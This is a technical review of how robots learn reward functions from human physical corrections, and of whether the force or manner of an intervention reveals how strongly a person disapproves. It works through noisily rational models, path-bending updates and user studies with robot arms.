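# How AI systems can judge the strength of human disapproval from the way people intervene

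## What a correction can reveal beyond the fact that it happened

In robotics and machine learning, learning from corrections means that a system changes its behaviour after a person steps in. The person might push a robot arm to one side, take the wheel of a self-driving car, or stop a software agent halfway through a job. For a long time engineers treated physical contact as a disturbance. The most common scheme, impedance control, makes a robot arm yield to a push like a spring and return to its planned path once the person lets go. Since the mid-2010s roboticists have increasingly treated the push as information, because people rarely push a machine that is already doing what they want.

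*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee from a cabinet down to a table while a person sits nearby. The arm tilts the mug, or carries it higher above the table than the person likes. Suppose the mug is full. The person might ease the arm down with two fingers, shove it, or wait until the mug is about to spill on a laptop and then grab the arm. A bystander would probably guess that these objections differ in strength, but many current systems would record all three as the same event.

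Reinforcement learning systems, which learn from numerical rewards, usually treat an intervention as a yes-or-no sign of failure, according to *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The system in that paper deducts 1 point for the step just before a person takes over, compared with 10 points for finishing the task, and the deduction is the same however the person took over. Other systems learn from what the person did next, but they also treat all corrections alike. In *π∗0.6* (2025), which describes a large robot-control model, the training procedure labels every corrective action by a person "positive". The shop robot in *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) learns from the same kind of blanket label, even where the system's own estimate rates the action poorly.

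The π∗0.6 paper calls its label reasonable if experts always correct well, but that assumption is doubtful. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, and the human action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. So a correction is a noisy signal even before anyone tries to infer how strong the disapproval was.

### What the person wants, and what stepping in costs

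An intervention is any act by which a person interrupts a system or takes over from it while it is working. A correction is an intervention that also shows or tells the system what to do instead. Pressing a robot's stop button is only an intervention, while easing its arm lower is also a correction because it shows the robot where the arm should be. The intensity of an intervention is its measurable strength, such as its force in newtons, speed, duration or number of repeats. Its manner is how the person makes it, which includes whether the movement is abrupt or smooth, as well as the person's tone, facial expression and choice of words.

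Researchers connect this to what the person wants through a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour. Losey and colleagues' version multiplies each feature of the task, such as how upright the mug is or how close it stays to the table, by a weight and adds up the results. The robot can measure the features, but only the person knows the weights, which differ between people and can change from day to day.

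"Strength of disapproval" here means the value gap, which is the score of the behaviour the person wanted minus the score of what the robot is doing. The opposing quantity is effort, meaning the exertion, time or attention the intervention takes. Losey and colleagues make effort proportional to the square of the applied force, so pushing twice as hard counts as four times the effort. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that learns from pushes and spoken comments together, measures effort as the squared distance between the original path and the corrected one.

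People also let small faults pass. A person's intervention threshold is how bad the behaviour must look before they step in. In one of the models that Wang (2026) tests in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, the threshold is a fixed amount that the value gap must exceed before an intervention becomes likely.

### The noisily rational model

People do not always do what is best by their own lights. They misjudge the tilt of a mug, react late, or cannot be bothered. The usual way to allow for this is the noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model. It gives every option some probability, and gives better options exponentially more:

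P(choice) = exp(β × reward of that choice) ÷ the sum of exp(β × reward) over all options

In this example, a person can either stop the robot or let it carry on, and wants to stop it. Stopping scores 0. If carrying on means a few drops on the table, it scores −1, so the value gap is 1. With β set to 1, the two exponentials are 1 and 0.37, so the person stops the robot with probability 1 ÷ 1.37, or 73%. If carrying on means coffee in the laptop and scores −3, the exponentials are 1 and 0.05, and the probability rises to 95%.

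The coefficient β sets how closely choices follow reward. At β = 0 the person picks at random, 50–50 in this case, whatever the stakes, and as β grows without limit, the probability of picking the best option approaches 1. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) justifies the formula by considering someone who settles for "good enough" and on average falls short of the best reward by some fixed amount. The noisily rational distribution assumes nothing further about that person, and a bigger shortfall means a lower β.

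The formula multiplies β by the value gap, so a gap of 1 with β = 3 gives the same 95% as a gap of 3 with β = 1. A careful person with a mild objection can therefore stop the robot as often as an erratic person with a strong one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the general point that researchers cannot determine β without a calibration reward, meaning a task whose scoring they already know.

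Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimated β by asking people for feedback on tasks with known rewards. They found that overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. If the system assumes too high a value, it treats a slip as a deliberate choice and becomes confident in the wrong reward function. If it assumes too low a value, it mostly stays unsure. They also argue that β should differ between kinds of feedback, because some are harder to give. In their small study, seven users demonstrated routes with deliberately slippery controls, and a fitted β worked better than the default of 1. Fitting mattered much less for simple comparisons between two routes, which the users answered almost perfectly. A shove against a heavy robot arm presumably calls for a lower β than a press on a button.

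The formula subtracts the effort of intervening. Suppose the person must get up and cross the room to reach the robot, and this effort counts as 2. Stopping the robot then scores −2 instead of 0, and someone with a value gap of 1 does it only 27% of the time. The rest of the time they stay in their chair, even though they still dislike the drops on the table.

### Two options for a button, a range for a push

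Jeon and colleagues' larger aim was to show that one formula can be used to interpret almost any human signal. They call the framework reward-rational choice. The model's designer has to supply the options the person was choosing from, including unstated ones, and a rule that turns each option into robot behaviour so that the reward function can score it.

A person with a stop button can press "off" or do nothing. These two options come from the off-switch game, a formal model of a person deciding whether to shut a robot down. "Off" stands for whatever the robot had done up to that moment followed by standing still, and doing nothing stands for the rest of the planned path. Reward and punishment also have two options, +1 and −1, where −1 stands for the behaviour the person had expected to see.

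Jeon and colleagues open their paper with a person who turns a robot off "in a state of panic", and they suggest the robot should infer that its next move had "a tragically low reward". But their formal model doesn't include panic among the person's options. It treats turning the robot off calmly and turning it off frantically as the same choice, so it can't represent how strongly the person disapproves.

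A press that takes no effort reveals little about the size of the value gap. Suppose the system starts with even odds between a value gap of 1 and a value gap of 3, with β = 1 and no effort cost. The press has a probability of 73% under the small gap and 95% under the large one, so observing it raises the probability of the large gap only from 50% to 57%. Other pairs of positive gaps would not reveal much more, because every positive gap makes the press more likely than not, and so the press can never be more than twice as likely under one gap as under another. Now add the walk across the room, with an effort cost of 2. The press has a probability of 27% under the small gap and 73% under the large one, so observing it raises the probability of the large gap from 50% to 73%, which makes it stronger evidence than the effortless press.

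Physical corrections look more promising because the person can move the arm by any amount in any direction. Jeon and colleagues' framework treats each possible displacement as a separate option, so a 2-centimetre nudge and a 20-centimetre shove are different choices. But displacement only describes where the person put the arm. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) reviews this family of methods and finds that they all use the robot's displacement as the feedback. A model that records only displacement can't distinguish a slow, steady push from a violent jerk if both leave the arm 10 centimetres lower.

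A stop button can be modelled as offering more than two options. Ghosal and colleagues treat an emergency stop as a choice of stopping time, so a path with a hundred steps offers about a hundred options, and the timing of the press is informative too. Jeon and colleagues suggest also treating the type of intervention as a choice. If someone could have adjusted a robot's arm but switched the robot off instead, that choice is informative. They tested the idea with simulated people in a grid world containing lava. When every available adjustment led through the lava, a learner that took account of the unused option ruled out more wrong reward functions than one that did not. The gain depended on the simulated person choosing sensibly between adjusting the robot and switching it off. When the person chose at random, a learner that assumed a sensible choice formed badly mistaken beliefs.

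The same framework could include the mug example, with "ease it down", "shove" and "grab" as separate options, each requiring its own amount of effort. The hard part is knowing why the person chose one over another.

### Effort as evidence of value

The intuition that people go to more trouble for what they want more appears very early in life. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, showed animations to 80 infants across three experiments. In the first, a circle had two companions, a square and a triangle. To reach the square, it jumped a low barrier but turned back at a medium one. To reach the triangle, it jumped the medium barrier but turned back at a high one. Then both companions appeared at equal distances on level ground, and the circle went to one of them.

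Infants tend to look longer at what surprises them. They looked for an average of 28.4 seconds when the circle chose the square, for which it had done less, and 21.8 seconds when it chose the triangle. In case the infants were tracking only height or distance, the researchers replaced the barriers with ramps of varying steepness, and then with gaps of varying width. The pattern held both times (30.9 seconds against 27.1, and 23.1 against 17.5). The circle approached each companion equally often, so the infants could not have been just counting visits.

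Liu and colleagues explain the result by proposing that an agent acts to maximise reward minus effort. An observer who assumes this can infer the value of a goal from the agent's actions. Jumping the medium barrier shows that the triangle is worth at least that much effort to the agent, and refusing the high one shows that it is worth no more than the effort of that jump. Older children and adults draw similar conclusions from effort, according to the McGovern Institute's *How badly do you want something* (2017).

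Robots have more trouble than the infants did in inferring value from effort, so a harder push may not mean a larger value gap. The infants watched one character throughout, could see how much effort each action took, and saw what the character refused to do as well as what it did. A robot that feels a shove has to guess how much effort it took this particular person, and it rarely finds out what greater effort they would have refused. The experiment is also evidence about how observers reason, and it doesn't test whether people who push robots behave as that reasoning assumes.

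### Other reasons to push hard

Reward minus cost can explain extra force only by what the force buys. Someone who could have nudged the arm and shoved it instead should have gained something by it, such as speed or distance. Some causes of a hard push buy nothing at all. An intervention might be more intense because:

- The value gap is larger. Coffee over a laptop is worse than coffee over a tray, and this is the cause the system is trying to measure.
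- The matter is urgent. A person who grabs the arm at the last moment may have had no gentler option left. *Stress Tracker*, a study of trackpad use, cites earlier work in which time pressure and verbal provocation together raised muscle activity in people using a computer mouse.
- The robot has further to go. If the arm behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, holding it 5 centimetres off its path takes 10 newtons and holding it 15 centimetres off takes 30, whatever the person feels.
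- Frustration has built up, perhaps over the third spill of the morning, perhaps over something unrelated. *Stress Tracker* also cites a study of people playing a game on an iPod, in which the speed and contact area of finger strokes were among the main features a model used to predict frustration.
- The person does not trust the robot. Someone who saw it drop a mug last week may seize the arm when nothing is wrong. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier system, Sirius, uses interventions to estimate trust.
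- The person is strong. *Asian Reference Values for Handgrip Strength, Gait Speed, Five‐Times‐Sit‐to‐Stand Test, Muscle Mass* gives figures for women aged 25 to 29: the 5th percentile for grip is 13 kilograms and the 95th is 36, almost three times as much.

Telling these causes apart is the central problem in judging the strength of disapproval from an intervention. A force of 30 newtons could come from a strong person in a hurry who objects mildly, or from a weaker person with plenty of time who objects seriously. The right response depends on the cause, since a large value gap calls for a real change in the robot's objective, distrust might call for slower movement or an explanation, and physical strength calls for no change.

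It can even be unclear what the person is objecting to. Abi Nader and colleagues point out that the same tug on a steering wheel near a construction zone could mean "avoid the cones", "change lanes" or "stay close to the puddles".

Wang trained models on 876 corrections from 120 people. The robot's actions before a correction predicted when people would intervene better than the corrected path did, while the corrected path was particularly useful for working out what they wanted. A model that used both did well on both tasks, including for people it had not seen in training. The data included the robot's planned path, the moment of intervention and the corrected path, but not how hard anyone pushed.

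## How a robot turns the force of a push into a changed objective

Many robot arms sense or estimate the torque, or twisting force, at each joint, so they can register how hard someone is pushing. Under impedance control this measurement matters only while the push lasts. Losey and colleagues describe the arm's motion with one equation:

M × (acceleration error) + B × (velocity error) + K × (position error) = torque from the person

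Each error is the difference between the arm's actual and planned motion. The designer chooses the inertia M, the damping B and the stiffness K, and a lower stiffness makes the arm easier to push aside. Once the person lets go, the right-hand side is zero and the arm returns to its path. Someone who wants a mug carried closer to the table has to hold the arm down for the whole trip, and again on the next one.

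Other traditional responses to contact include stopping, going limp so that the person can move the arm freely, and delaying the rest of the motion. Some controllers soften the arm as the person pushes harder. In all these cases, the robot returns to its original plan afterwards, because the push hasn't changed the objective that produced the plan.

Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, proposed that a push should change the robot's objective. They reasoned that if a person had to step in, the objective was probably wrong. The same four researchers gave a fuller derivation and a second experiment in the later paper by Losey and colleagues. Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018) explains that a push is treated as a disturbance if the robot's designers assume the objective is correct, and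 as an observation if they allow that it may be wrong.

### A model of why people push

Both papers score behaviour with the same reward function:

reward = θ · φ − λ‖u_h‖²

Here φ stands for the features and θ for their weights, which the robot has to estimate. The person applies the torque u_h, and the constant λ sets how heavily effort is penalized.

The next ingredient is an observation model, which gives the probability of each possible push for a given set of weights:

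P(u_h) ∝ exp(Q)

Q is the expected total reward if the person makes that push and the robot behaves perfectly from then on. This is the noisily rational model with β set to 1 and every possible push as an option. A model that treated pushes as pure disturbances would give them all the same probability whatever the weights, so the robot would learn nothing about the weights from a push.

In this exact form, the model does treat effort as evidence of value, because a hard push takes more effort from the person. But it is hard to compute, since the robot would have to work out Q for every push and every possible set of weights while someone is holding its arm. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore simplify the model. Their robot keeps a single best estimate of the weights instead of a probability for each possible set, and it plans as if no more pushes were coming. It also compares whole paths instead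 of individual actions, so it needs a way to turn a momentary force into a path.

### Bending the planned path

The robot takes its planned path, ξ_r, and bends it in the direction of the push to get the path it assumes the person wanted, ξ_h:

ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U_h

U_h contains the person's torque at the moment of the push and zeros at every other moment. The matrix A links each point on the path to its neighbours, so the path bends smoothly. Without those links, only the point where the person pushed would move, and the path would have a spike. Suppose the path has five movable points between a fixed start and end, and A penalises differences in how far neighbouring points move. A push that lowers the middle point by 3 centimetres then lowers the points on either side by 2 centimetres and the outer two by 1 centimetre.

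The constant μ converts force into distance. The formula is linear, so doubling the force doubles the bend. The designer sets μ in advance, and the person pushing the robot can't change it directly.

### Updating the weights

The robot then adds up each feature along the two paths and compares the totals. Writing Φ for these totals, the update is:

new θ = old θ + α(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

If the bent path scores higher on a feature than the planned one, the robot increases the weight on that feature. The learning rate α determines the size of the increase.

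Suppose the feature is closeness to the table, its weight is 0.2, and α is 0.5. Someone pushes the mug down with 3 newtons of force, and the bent path scores 0.3 higher on closeness. The new weight is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35. If they instead push with 6 newtons and the path scores 0.6 higher, the new weight is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. The robot plans a new path with the new weight and follows it under impedance control, so the person can still push it aside. If a push lasts longer than one update, the robot counts it again at the next update.

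Changing the weights also affects parts of the path the person didn't touch. If they push the arm closer to one table, it will also pass closer to a second table further on. Losey and colleagues compared this with a simpler method that bends the path without changing the objective. In a simulation where the coffee had to stay clear of a laptop, the learning robot followed the desired path without help after four corrections. The simpler method required more corrections and more effort from the simulated person.

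Losey and colleagues also had the robot replan from the start of the path rather than from wherever the person had moved the arm. Replanning from the arm's current position would save computation, but the arm would never resist. People use that resistance to feel where the robot plans to go, and without it they can't tell whether they need to push again.

### What happens to the effort term

The reward function includes a penalty for effort, but the update rule does not. The penalty disappears in the step between them.

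After the simplifications, the robot looks for the weights that make the following quantity as large as possible, without moving too far from its initial estimate:

R(ξ_h) − R(ξ_r) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²

R is the task reward of a whole path. The last term stands in for effort, assuming that a bigger bend in the path took a harder push. Its value doesn't depend on the weights, so it can't help choose between them. Bajcsy and colleagues point this out and drop the term.

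Effort drops out only because of the approximation. The exact model calculates the probability of a path by dividing by a total over every path the person could have chosen, and that total depends on both the weights and the penalty on effort.

Suppose a robot arm moves in one dimension, each centimetre of movement is worth θ to the person, and pushing it d centimetres takes λd² of effort. The person's best choice is d = θ ÷ 2λ, so a robot that sees a movement of d should infer a weight of 2λd. If λ is 0.1, a 10-centimetre correction implies a weight of 2. If pushing takes the person twice as much effort, the same correction implies a weight of 4, but Bajcsy and colleagues' update gives the same result in both cases. The infants in Liu and colleagues' experiments drew this kind of inference from effort when they saw a character jump a higher barrier.

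The robot treats force as a measure of how far the person wants the path moved, not how much they mind. One person might think it vital that the mug is 2 centimetres further from a laptop, while another would quite like it 20 centimetres lower. If each pushes just hard enough to get what they want, the second person's push changes the weights more.

In the worked example, the harder push implies a larger gap in value between the bent path and the planned one. Calculated with the new weight, the gap is 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.105 after the 3-newton push and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 after the 6-newton push. This difference comes entirely from the assumption that extra force means extra distance, but people push hard for many other reasons.

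Losey and colleagues used a simulation with a single unknown weight to test how much their shortcuts worsened performance. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with ideal behaviour. Normalised regret was 0.62 for their method and 0.55 for a much slower one that kept a full set of probabilities. The difference is small for a method that works in real time. However, the slower method only had to decide whether the weight was 0 or 1, so the comparison gives little evidence of whether either method could judge how much the person cared.

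### Ten people and a robot carrying a cup

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on a JACO2, a seven-joint arm made by Kinova. The ten participants were from the University of California, Berkeley, and had technical backgrounds, but none had used this arm before. In each task, the arm carried a cup for 15 seconds with a flawed objective that made it tilt the cup, hold it too high above the table, or take it over a laptop. Each person did every task twice with a learning robot and twice with a robot that used only impedance control.

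Learning reduced the total torque people applied, the time they spent in contact with the arm, and the robot's error on the feature they were correcting. All three reductions were statistically significant (F = 86.29, 75.52 and 21.85, with p < 0.0001 for each). On seven-point scales, participants' ratings of how well the robot understood them rose from 1.70 with impedance control to 5.10 with learning, ratings of how little effort it needed rose from 1.25 to 5.10, and ratings of collaboration rose from 1.80 to 4.80. They did not find the learning robot more predictable (4.70, against 4.90 for impedance control).

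This is good evidence that the update moves the weights in a useful direction, although a robot that learns nothing is a weak baseline. It isn't evidence that people push harder when they disapprove more strongly. The researchers chose the objective, showed participants the path they wanted, and asked them to intervene as little as possible. That made performance measurable, but participants weren't expressing their own objections, and the instructions discouraged them from pushing harder than necessary.

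One participant said that a hard enough push sometimes made the robot "fall into another mode" and then do the task correctly. Someone who learns this may push harder next time because it works, whether or not they disapprove more strongly.

### Learning from one feature at a time

It is hard to push an arm with seven joints and change only one feature of its motion. A person who presses the mug down may also tip it slightly, and the update above would then adjust the weight on tilt as well. They would have to push again to undo this unintended change.

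Losey and colleagues address this by assuming that each push is meant to change only one weight. In their model, the person pushes the features in the direction that changing that weight would move them. Calculating those directions takes too long, so they assume that each weight mainly affects its own feature. The robot then updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. For example, if a push changes closeness to the table by 0.6 and tilt by 0.2, the robot updates only the weight on closeness. The researchers first normalise the features to a common scale so that the changes can be compared. The person can still correct a different feature a moment later.

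Learning from one feature at a time helps when people are clumsy. In one simulation, a noisy simulated person tended to pull the arm towards their own body while trying to lower it. This person had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when it learned from every feature at once, and 3.56 when it learned from one at a time. With a simulated person who pushed perfectly, the two methods behaved identically.

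Twelve people then tried both versions on the JACO2 arm. In one task the robot held the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The researchers told participants which version they were using and how it worked, but did not tell them to correct one thing at a time.

With two faults to fix, one-at-a-time learning brought the final weights closer to the correct ones (p < 0.0001). With only the height wrong, the overall difference was not significant. The robot kept the cup at a better angle but did worse on height, the feature people were trying to fix (p < 0.001). In both tasks, one-at-a-time learning made fewer updates in the wrong direction. Participants thought it was better at learning what they meant (p = 0.031) and left them with less to undo (p < 0.01). They did not rate themselves as more successful teachers, and neither the total force nor the time in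 contact changed significantly.

The rule can also mislead anyone trying to judge disapproval, because it keeps only the feature that changed most, which may not be the one the person cared about most. If someone lowers a full mug a long way and straightens it a little, the straightening may have been the urgent part, but the robot will learn only about height.

### When extra force makes the robot learn less

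*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) brought effort back into the calculation to address pushes that the robot's features can't explain, rather than as a sign of strong feeling. If a robot's only feature is height and someone pushes it to straighten the cup, the robot will learn from whatever change in height the push happened to cause.

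Their method works out the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. It then estimates β, the coefficient that sets how closely people's choices follow reward, from the effort the person seems to have wasted:

β = k ÷ (2λ × (‖actual push‖² − ‖gentlest push‖²))

The number k is the dimension of the push. Suppose the gentlest push is 3 newtons. Someone who uses 3.2 newtons exceeds the minimum by 10.24 − 9 = 1.24 units of squared force. Someone who uses 5 newtons, mostly sideways, exceeds it by 25 − 9 = 16, so their estimated β is about 13 times lower. A low β suggests that the person wanted something missing from the robot's list of features, so the robot shrinks its update, in the extreme case to zero.

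To calibrate the estimate, the researchers asked 12 people to make one correction each to a particular feature (height, distance from the person or the angle of the cup). The estimated β was significantly higher when the robot knew about the feature (p = 0.0017). They then ran a user study, also with 12 participants. Estimating β led to lower regret than keeping it fixed when people corrected something outside the robot's list of features (p = 0.001), but made no significant difference when they corrected something on the list (p = 0.9991).

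Under this formula, a harder push in exactly the right direction has more effect because it changes the features more. The robot discounts force in other directions, so it learns less from a furious, badly aimed shove than from a calm, accurate one. That seems reasonable for working out what to change, but it discards a possible sign of how much the person minds. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of the person. A robot using it could mistake anger for an interest in some feature it doesn't know about.

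The paper's appendix describes a more mundane way of losing information about force. Ideally the cycle would run 60 times a second, but planning a new path takes too long for that. Once the robot registers a push, it ignores further torque until the update is complete. If someone starts gently and then shoves, the update may not include the shove.

### Learning without the size of the push

In *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020) discard the size of corrections altogether, arguing that it is hard for people to get right. Suppose a mug is 10 centimetres too high, and errors above and below the ideal height are equally bad. Any downward correction of less than 20 centimetres is an improvement, but when the mug is only 1 centimetre too high, the correction has to be less than 2 centimetres. People therefore tend to overshoot as the robot gets close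 to what they want, and a method that relies on the size of the correction learns the wrong objective.

Jin and colleagues' alternative assumes only that a correction points in a direction that improves the motion, as half of all possible corrections do. Each correction rules out the weights under which its direction would make the motion worse, and they prove that the remaining weights converge on the true ones. They also tested the method in two games with human players and on a real quadrotor drone, and report higher success rates with fewer corrections than existing methods. So a robot can learn what someone wants without knowing how hard they pushed. This shows that the size of a push can be a poor guide to how far the robot should move, though not that it is meaningless.

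Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, dropped a different assumption, that the robot knows the relevant features in advance. They replaced the weighted list with a set of three neural networks that score the robot's states directly. The networks learn from full demonstrations, from corrections, and from people's rankings of different paths. For a correction, training raises this probability:

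P(corrected segment is better) = exp(R_corrected) ÷ (exp(R_corrected) + exp(R_original))

Training also compares the corrected segment with slightly distorted copies of itself. This assumes that the person put the arm about where they wanted it. The calculation does not use force. A 2-centimetre correction and a 20-centimetre correction each count as one win over the original, with no label marking either win as bigger.

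Fifteen people taught a Franka Emika arm from scratch, five for each of three tasks. They could give six pieces of feedback per method, which meant two of each type for the unified method. The unified method's final paths had lower regret than those of two of the three other methods on every task, and lower than all three when the task was to stay away from the user. Participants also rated it the best learner. Some may have preferred it partly because teaching took about 10 minutes, compared with more than 15 for two of the other methods.

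In tests with simulated people and a real robot arm, Mehta and Losey's more flexible method did no better than feature-based methods when the designer had supplied all the right features, and it did worse at keeping a cup upright. It generally did better when features were missing. Wang also turns each correction into comparisons between the corrected motion and the motion it replaced. These comparisons record which motion was better, but not by how much.

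### Force in recent systems

Researchers still use force in newer work, but mostly to find out what the person wants done. In *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a robot helps a person take a computer apart. The robot's camera can't detect an obstacle in its way, so the person briefly touches the arm. The system estimates the direction and size of the contact force and plans a path around the obstacle. The researchers also tested several touches in a row, because one may not be enough. The touch gives the robot information it lacked and may express no displeasure at all.

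*TATIC* (2026) estimates contact force from the torques in the robot's joints, so it needs no separate force sensor. A neural network processes the signal over time to produce a category for what the person wants to do next and numbers describing how the motion should change, but neither output measures how strongly the person objected.

*When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) uses the size of people's corrections to set how widely a robot searches for its own adjustments, with larger corrections leading to a wider search. The system finds the main directions in which people have moved the robot's joints and measures how large their corrections were along each one. The robot then tries adjustments within roughly that range and keeps those that earn the most reward on the task.

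A different kind of correction may show the strength of a preference more directly. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, the robot repeats the same motion while a person rearranges the objects around it in extended reality. If the person moves a virtual laptop out of the way, the correction must be about the laptop, whereas dragging the arm away from it changes several features at once. In one test with a cup beside the laptop, none of the models could learn from movements of the arm that only the laptop mattered, but one could when the laptop itself was moved. The researchers produced these examples themselves and have not yet run a user study.

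For future work, the researchers also suggest asking people for edits that are only just acceptable to them. If someone moves the laptop just far enough that they would stop objecting, its position shows how much safety they would trade for a shorter path. That would measure the strength of the preference without relying on how hard anyone pushed.

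## Why a harder push need not mean stronger disapproval

How hard someone pushes a robot depends on how much they mind what it is doing, but also on the size of the error, the effort of pushing and the robot's resistance. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how these factors combine.

### A model of a single push

A robot is carrying a mug d centimetres too high, and someone presses down on the arm with a force of f newtons. Each newton lowers the mug by μ centimetres, so an error of d − μf centimetres remains. The person chooses the force that makes this total as small as possible:

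k(d − μf)² + λf²

Here k is how much the person minds the error, and λ is how much effort costs them. Effort grows with the square of the force, as it does in the models of Losey and colleagues and of Bobu and colleagues. Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives the best force:

f* = kμd ÷ (kμ² + λ)

The table applies this to three people, with μ and λ both set to 1. The value gap is kd², the value lost by leaving the mug where the robot had it.

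| | k | Error (d) | Force | Error left over | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 10 cm | 5 N | 5 cm | 100 |
| Ben | 4 | 6.25 cm | 5 N | 1.25 cm | 156 |
| Cara | 9 | 5 cm | 4.5 N | 0.5 cm | 225 |

Ana and Ben push equally hard, although Ben's value gap is more than 50% larger than Ana's. Cara pushes more gently than either of them but has the largest value gap.

The error each person leaves distinguishes them. Ana stops halfway because further improvement isn't worth the effort to her. Ben keeps going until only 1.25 centimetres remain. When μ and λ are 1, dividing the force by the leftover error gives exactly k, which is 1 for Ana, 4 for Ben and 9 for Cara.

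The robot can measure how far the mug moved but not the leftover error, because that depends on where the person wanted the mug, which is what the robot is trying to learn. Bajcsy and colleagues' path-bending update in effect assumes that no error is left over, so it would treat Ana as content with a mug that is still 5 centimetres too high.

Even if the robot knew the leftover error, it could work out only the ratio of k to λ. Someone who minds half as much as Ben, and for whom pushing takes half as much effort, would behave exactly as Ben does.

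Force also levels off as people mind more. With the mug 10 centimetres too high, someone with k = 1 pushes with 5 newtons, someone with k = 9 pushes with 9, and someone with k = 99 pushes with 9.9. Nobody in the model pushes with more than 10 newtons (d ÷ μ), because that already puts the mug exactly where they want it. So among people who mind a lot, force mainly reflects the size of the error. The model also doesn't account for people who shove in panic or to make a point.

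Some evidence supports the model's central assumption, that people put in more effort to leave less error. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to place shapes in holes of the matching colour. Corrections that took more physical effort tended to be more precise. But when the robot usually failed, this link was weaker if the arm exaggerated its movements to show where it was heading than if it took short, direct paths (p = 0.0075). The same effort may therefore not always produce the same precision.

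### The same error on a stiffer robot

Suppose the robot is stiffer, so that each newton moves the mug only half as far and μ falls to 0.5. Ben's force rises from 5 newtons to 6.25, while Ana's drops from 5 to 4, because only Ben minds enough to push harder against the extra resistance. If μ falls further, to 0.25, even Ben eases off. His force drops back to 5 newtons, which leaves 5 centimetres uncorrected.

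An engineer comparing force logs from the two robots might conclude that Ben had become angrier and Ana calmer, when only the hardware had changed. In principle, a robot could use this effect by varying its stiffness on the same error and checking whether the person's force rose or fell. That would work only if the person minded the error equally both times.

### Eight people correcting a robot's mistakes

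In *Ergodic Imitation with Corrections*, Pang, Anderson-Watson and Fitzsimons (2025) tested whether people use more force to correct worse errors. Eight people aged 18 to 35 supervised a seven-joint KUKA arm on three tasks. The arm put a round peg into a hole, poured foam balls from a cup into a basket while avoiding an obstacle, and drew a square on a whiteboard and then erased it.

The researchers programmed the errors in advance and sorted the runs into four classes:

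- No error: the robot did the task correctly and directly.
- Substandard: it finished the task by a longer, clumsier path. This class appeared only in the pouring task.
- Task failure: it put the peg in the wrong hole, for example, or poured too early, or drew a diamond.
- Safety: it hit something or moved the peg towards the participant. The drawing task had no errors of this class.

Participants saw the correct motion once and then each programmed version eight times, in random order. That made 40 runs each for the peg and pouring tasks and 32 for drawing. They could push the arm or press an emergency stop. The researchers expected people to respond to safety errors sooner, with more force and for longer.

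The force people applied differed by error type in every task (F = 347.8 for the peg, 185.1 for pouring and 51.3 for drawing, all with very small p-values). The time they spent correcting differed significantly only in the peg task (p = 0.020), not in pouring (p = 0.665) or drawing (p = 0.065). As the researchers had predicted, people applied especially strong forces in response to one of the collisions in the pouring task.

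Other results fit the prediction poorly. People sometimes pushed harder on runs with no error than on runs that would have failed. In the pouring task, force did not differ significantly between error-free runs and task failures. People also spent about as long correcting error-free runs as faulty ones. Pang and colleagues suggest that participants had begun to expect errors and did not trust the robot to avoid them. That expectation was reasonable, since four out of five runs in the peg and pouring tasks contained an error.

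In the peg task, force also differed significantly between every pair of error types, even between the two safety errors and between the two task failures. If force tracked how serious an error was, errors of the same class should have drawn similar forces. Perhaps participants saw the two safety errors as very different, but the published comparison uses the researchers' classes, not participants' own ratings of how bad each error was.

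### The robot's own resistance

Pang and colleagues suggest that at least part of the difference may have a simpler explanation, because the controller keeps pulling the arm back to its planned path and a more severe error therefore takes more force to overcome. They argue that this can't explain all of the difference, because people should then have applied the least force in error-free runs.

The robot arm had a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre, so holding it 10 centimetres off its path takes about 30 newtons, whether the path leads into an obstacle or safely around it. Someone who wrongly expects a collision and drags the arm well clear will therefore use a lot of force. The error-free runs count against the idea that people push harder when the robot's error is more severe, but they don't rule out the idea that force depends on how far people moved the arm.

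On an arm like this, measuring the force of a slow, steady push adds almost no information beyond the arm's displacement, because the force is just the stiffness multiplied by the distance. In a quick push, damping and inertia add to the resistance, so the force doesn't depend on displacement alone.

Resistance also varies widely between robots. In *Toward Interaction Dynamics* (2026), a person pushed on a robot's tool six times with 12 to 24 newtons and moved it by 0.5 to 3.7 millimetres. On Pang and colleagues' arm, the same forces would hold the tool 4 to 8 centimetres off its path. Even a single robot can resist more in one direction than in another. For their second experiment, Pang and colleagues set the stiffness to 1,500 newtons per metre along one axis and 100 along the other two, so a 10-centimetre correction would take 150 newtons along the first axis and 10 along either of the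 others.

Another problem is that the researchers measured "interaction force" as the average torque at the robot's joints while the arm was off its path. This torque depends on where people hold the arm and what position it is in, as well as how hard they push. A push of 10 newtons, for example, produces twice as much torque about a joint 60 centimetres away as about one 30 centimetres away.

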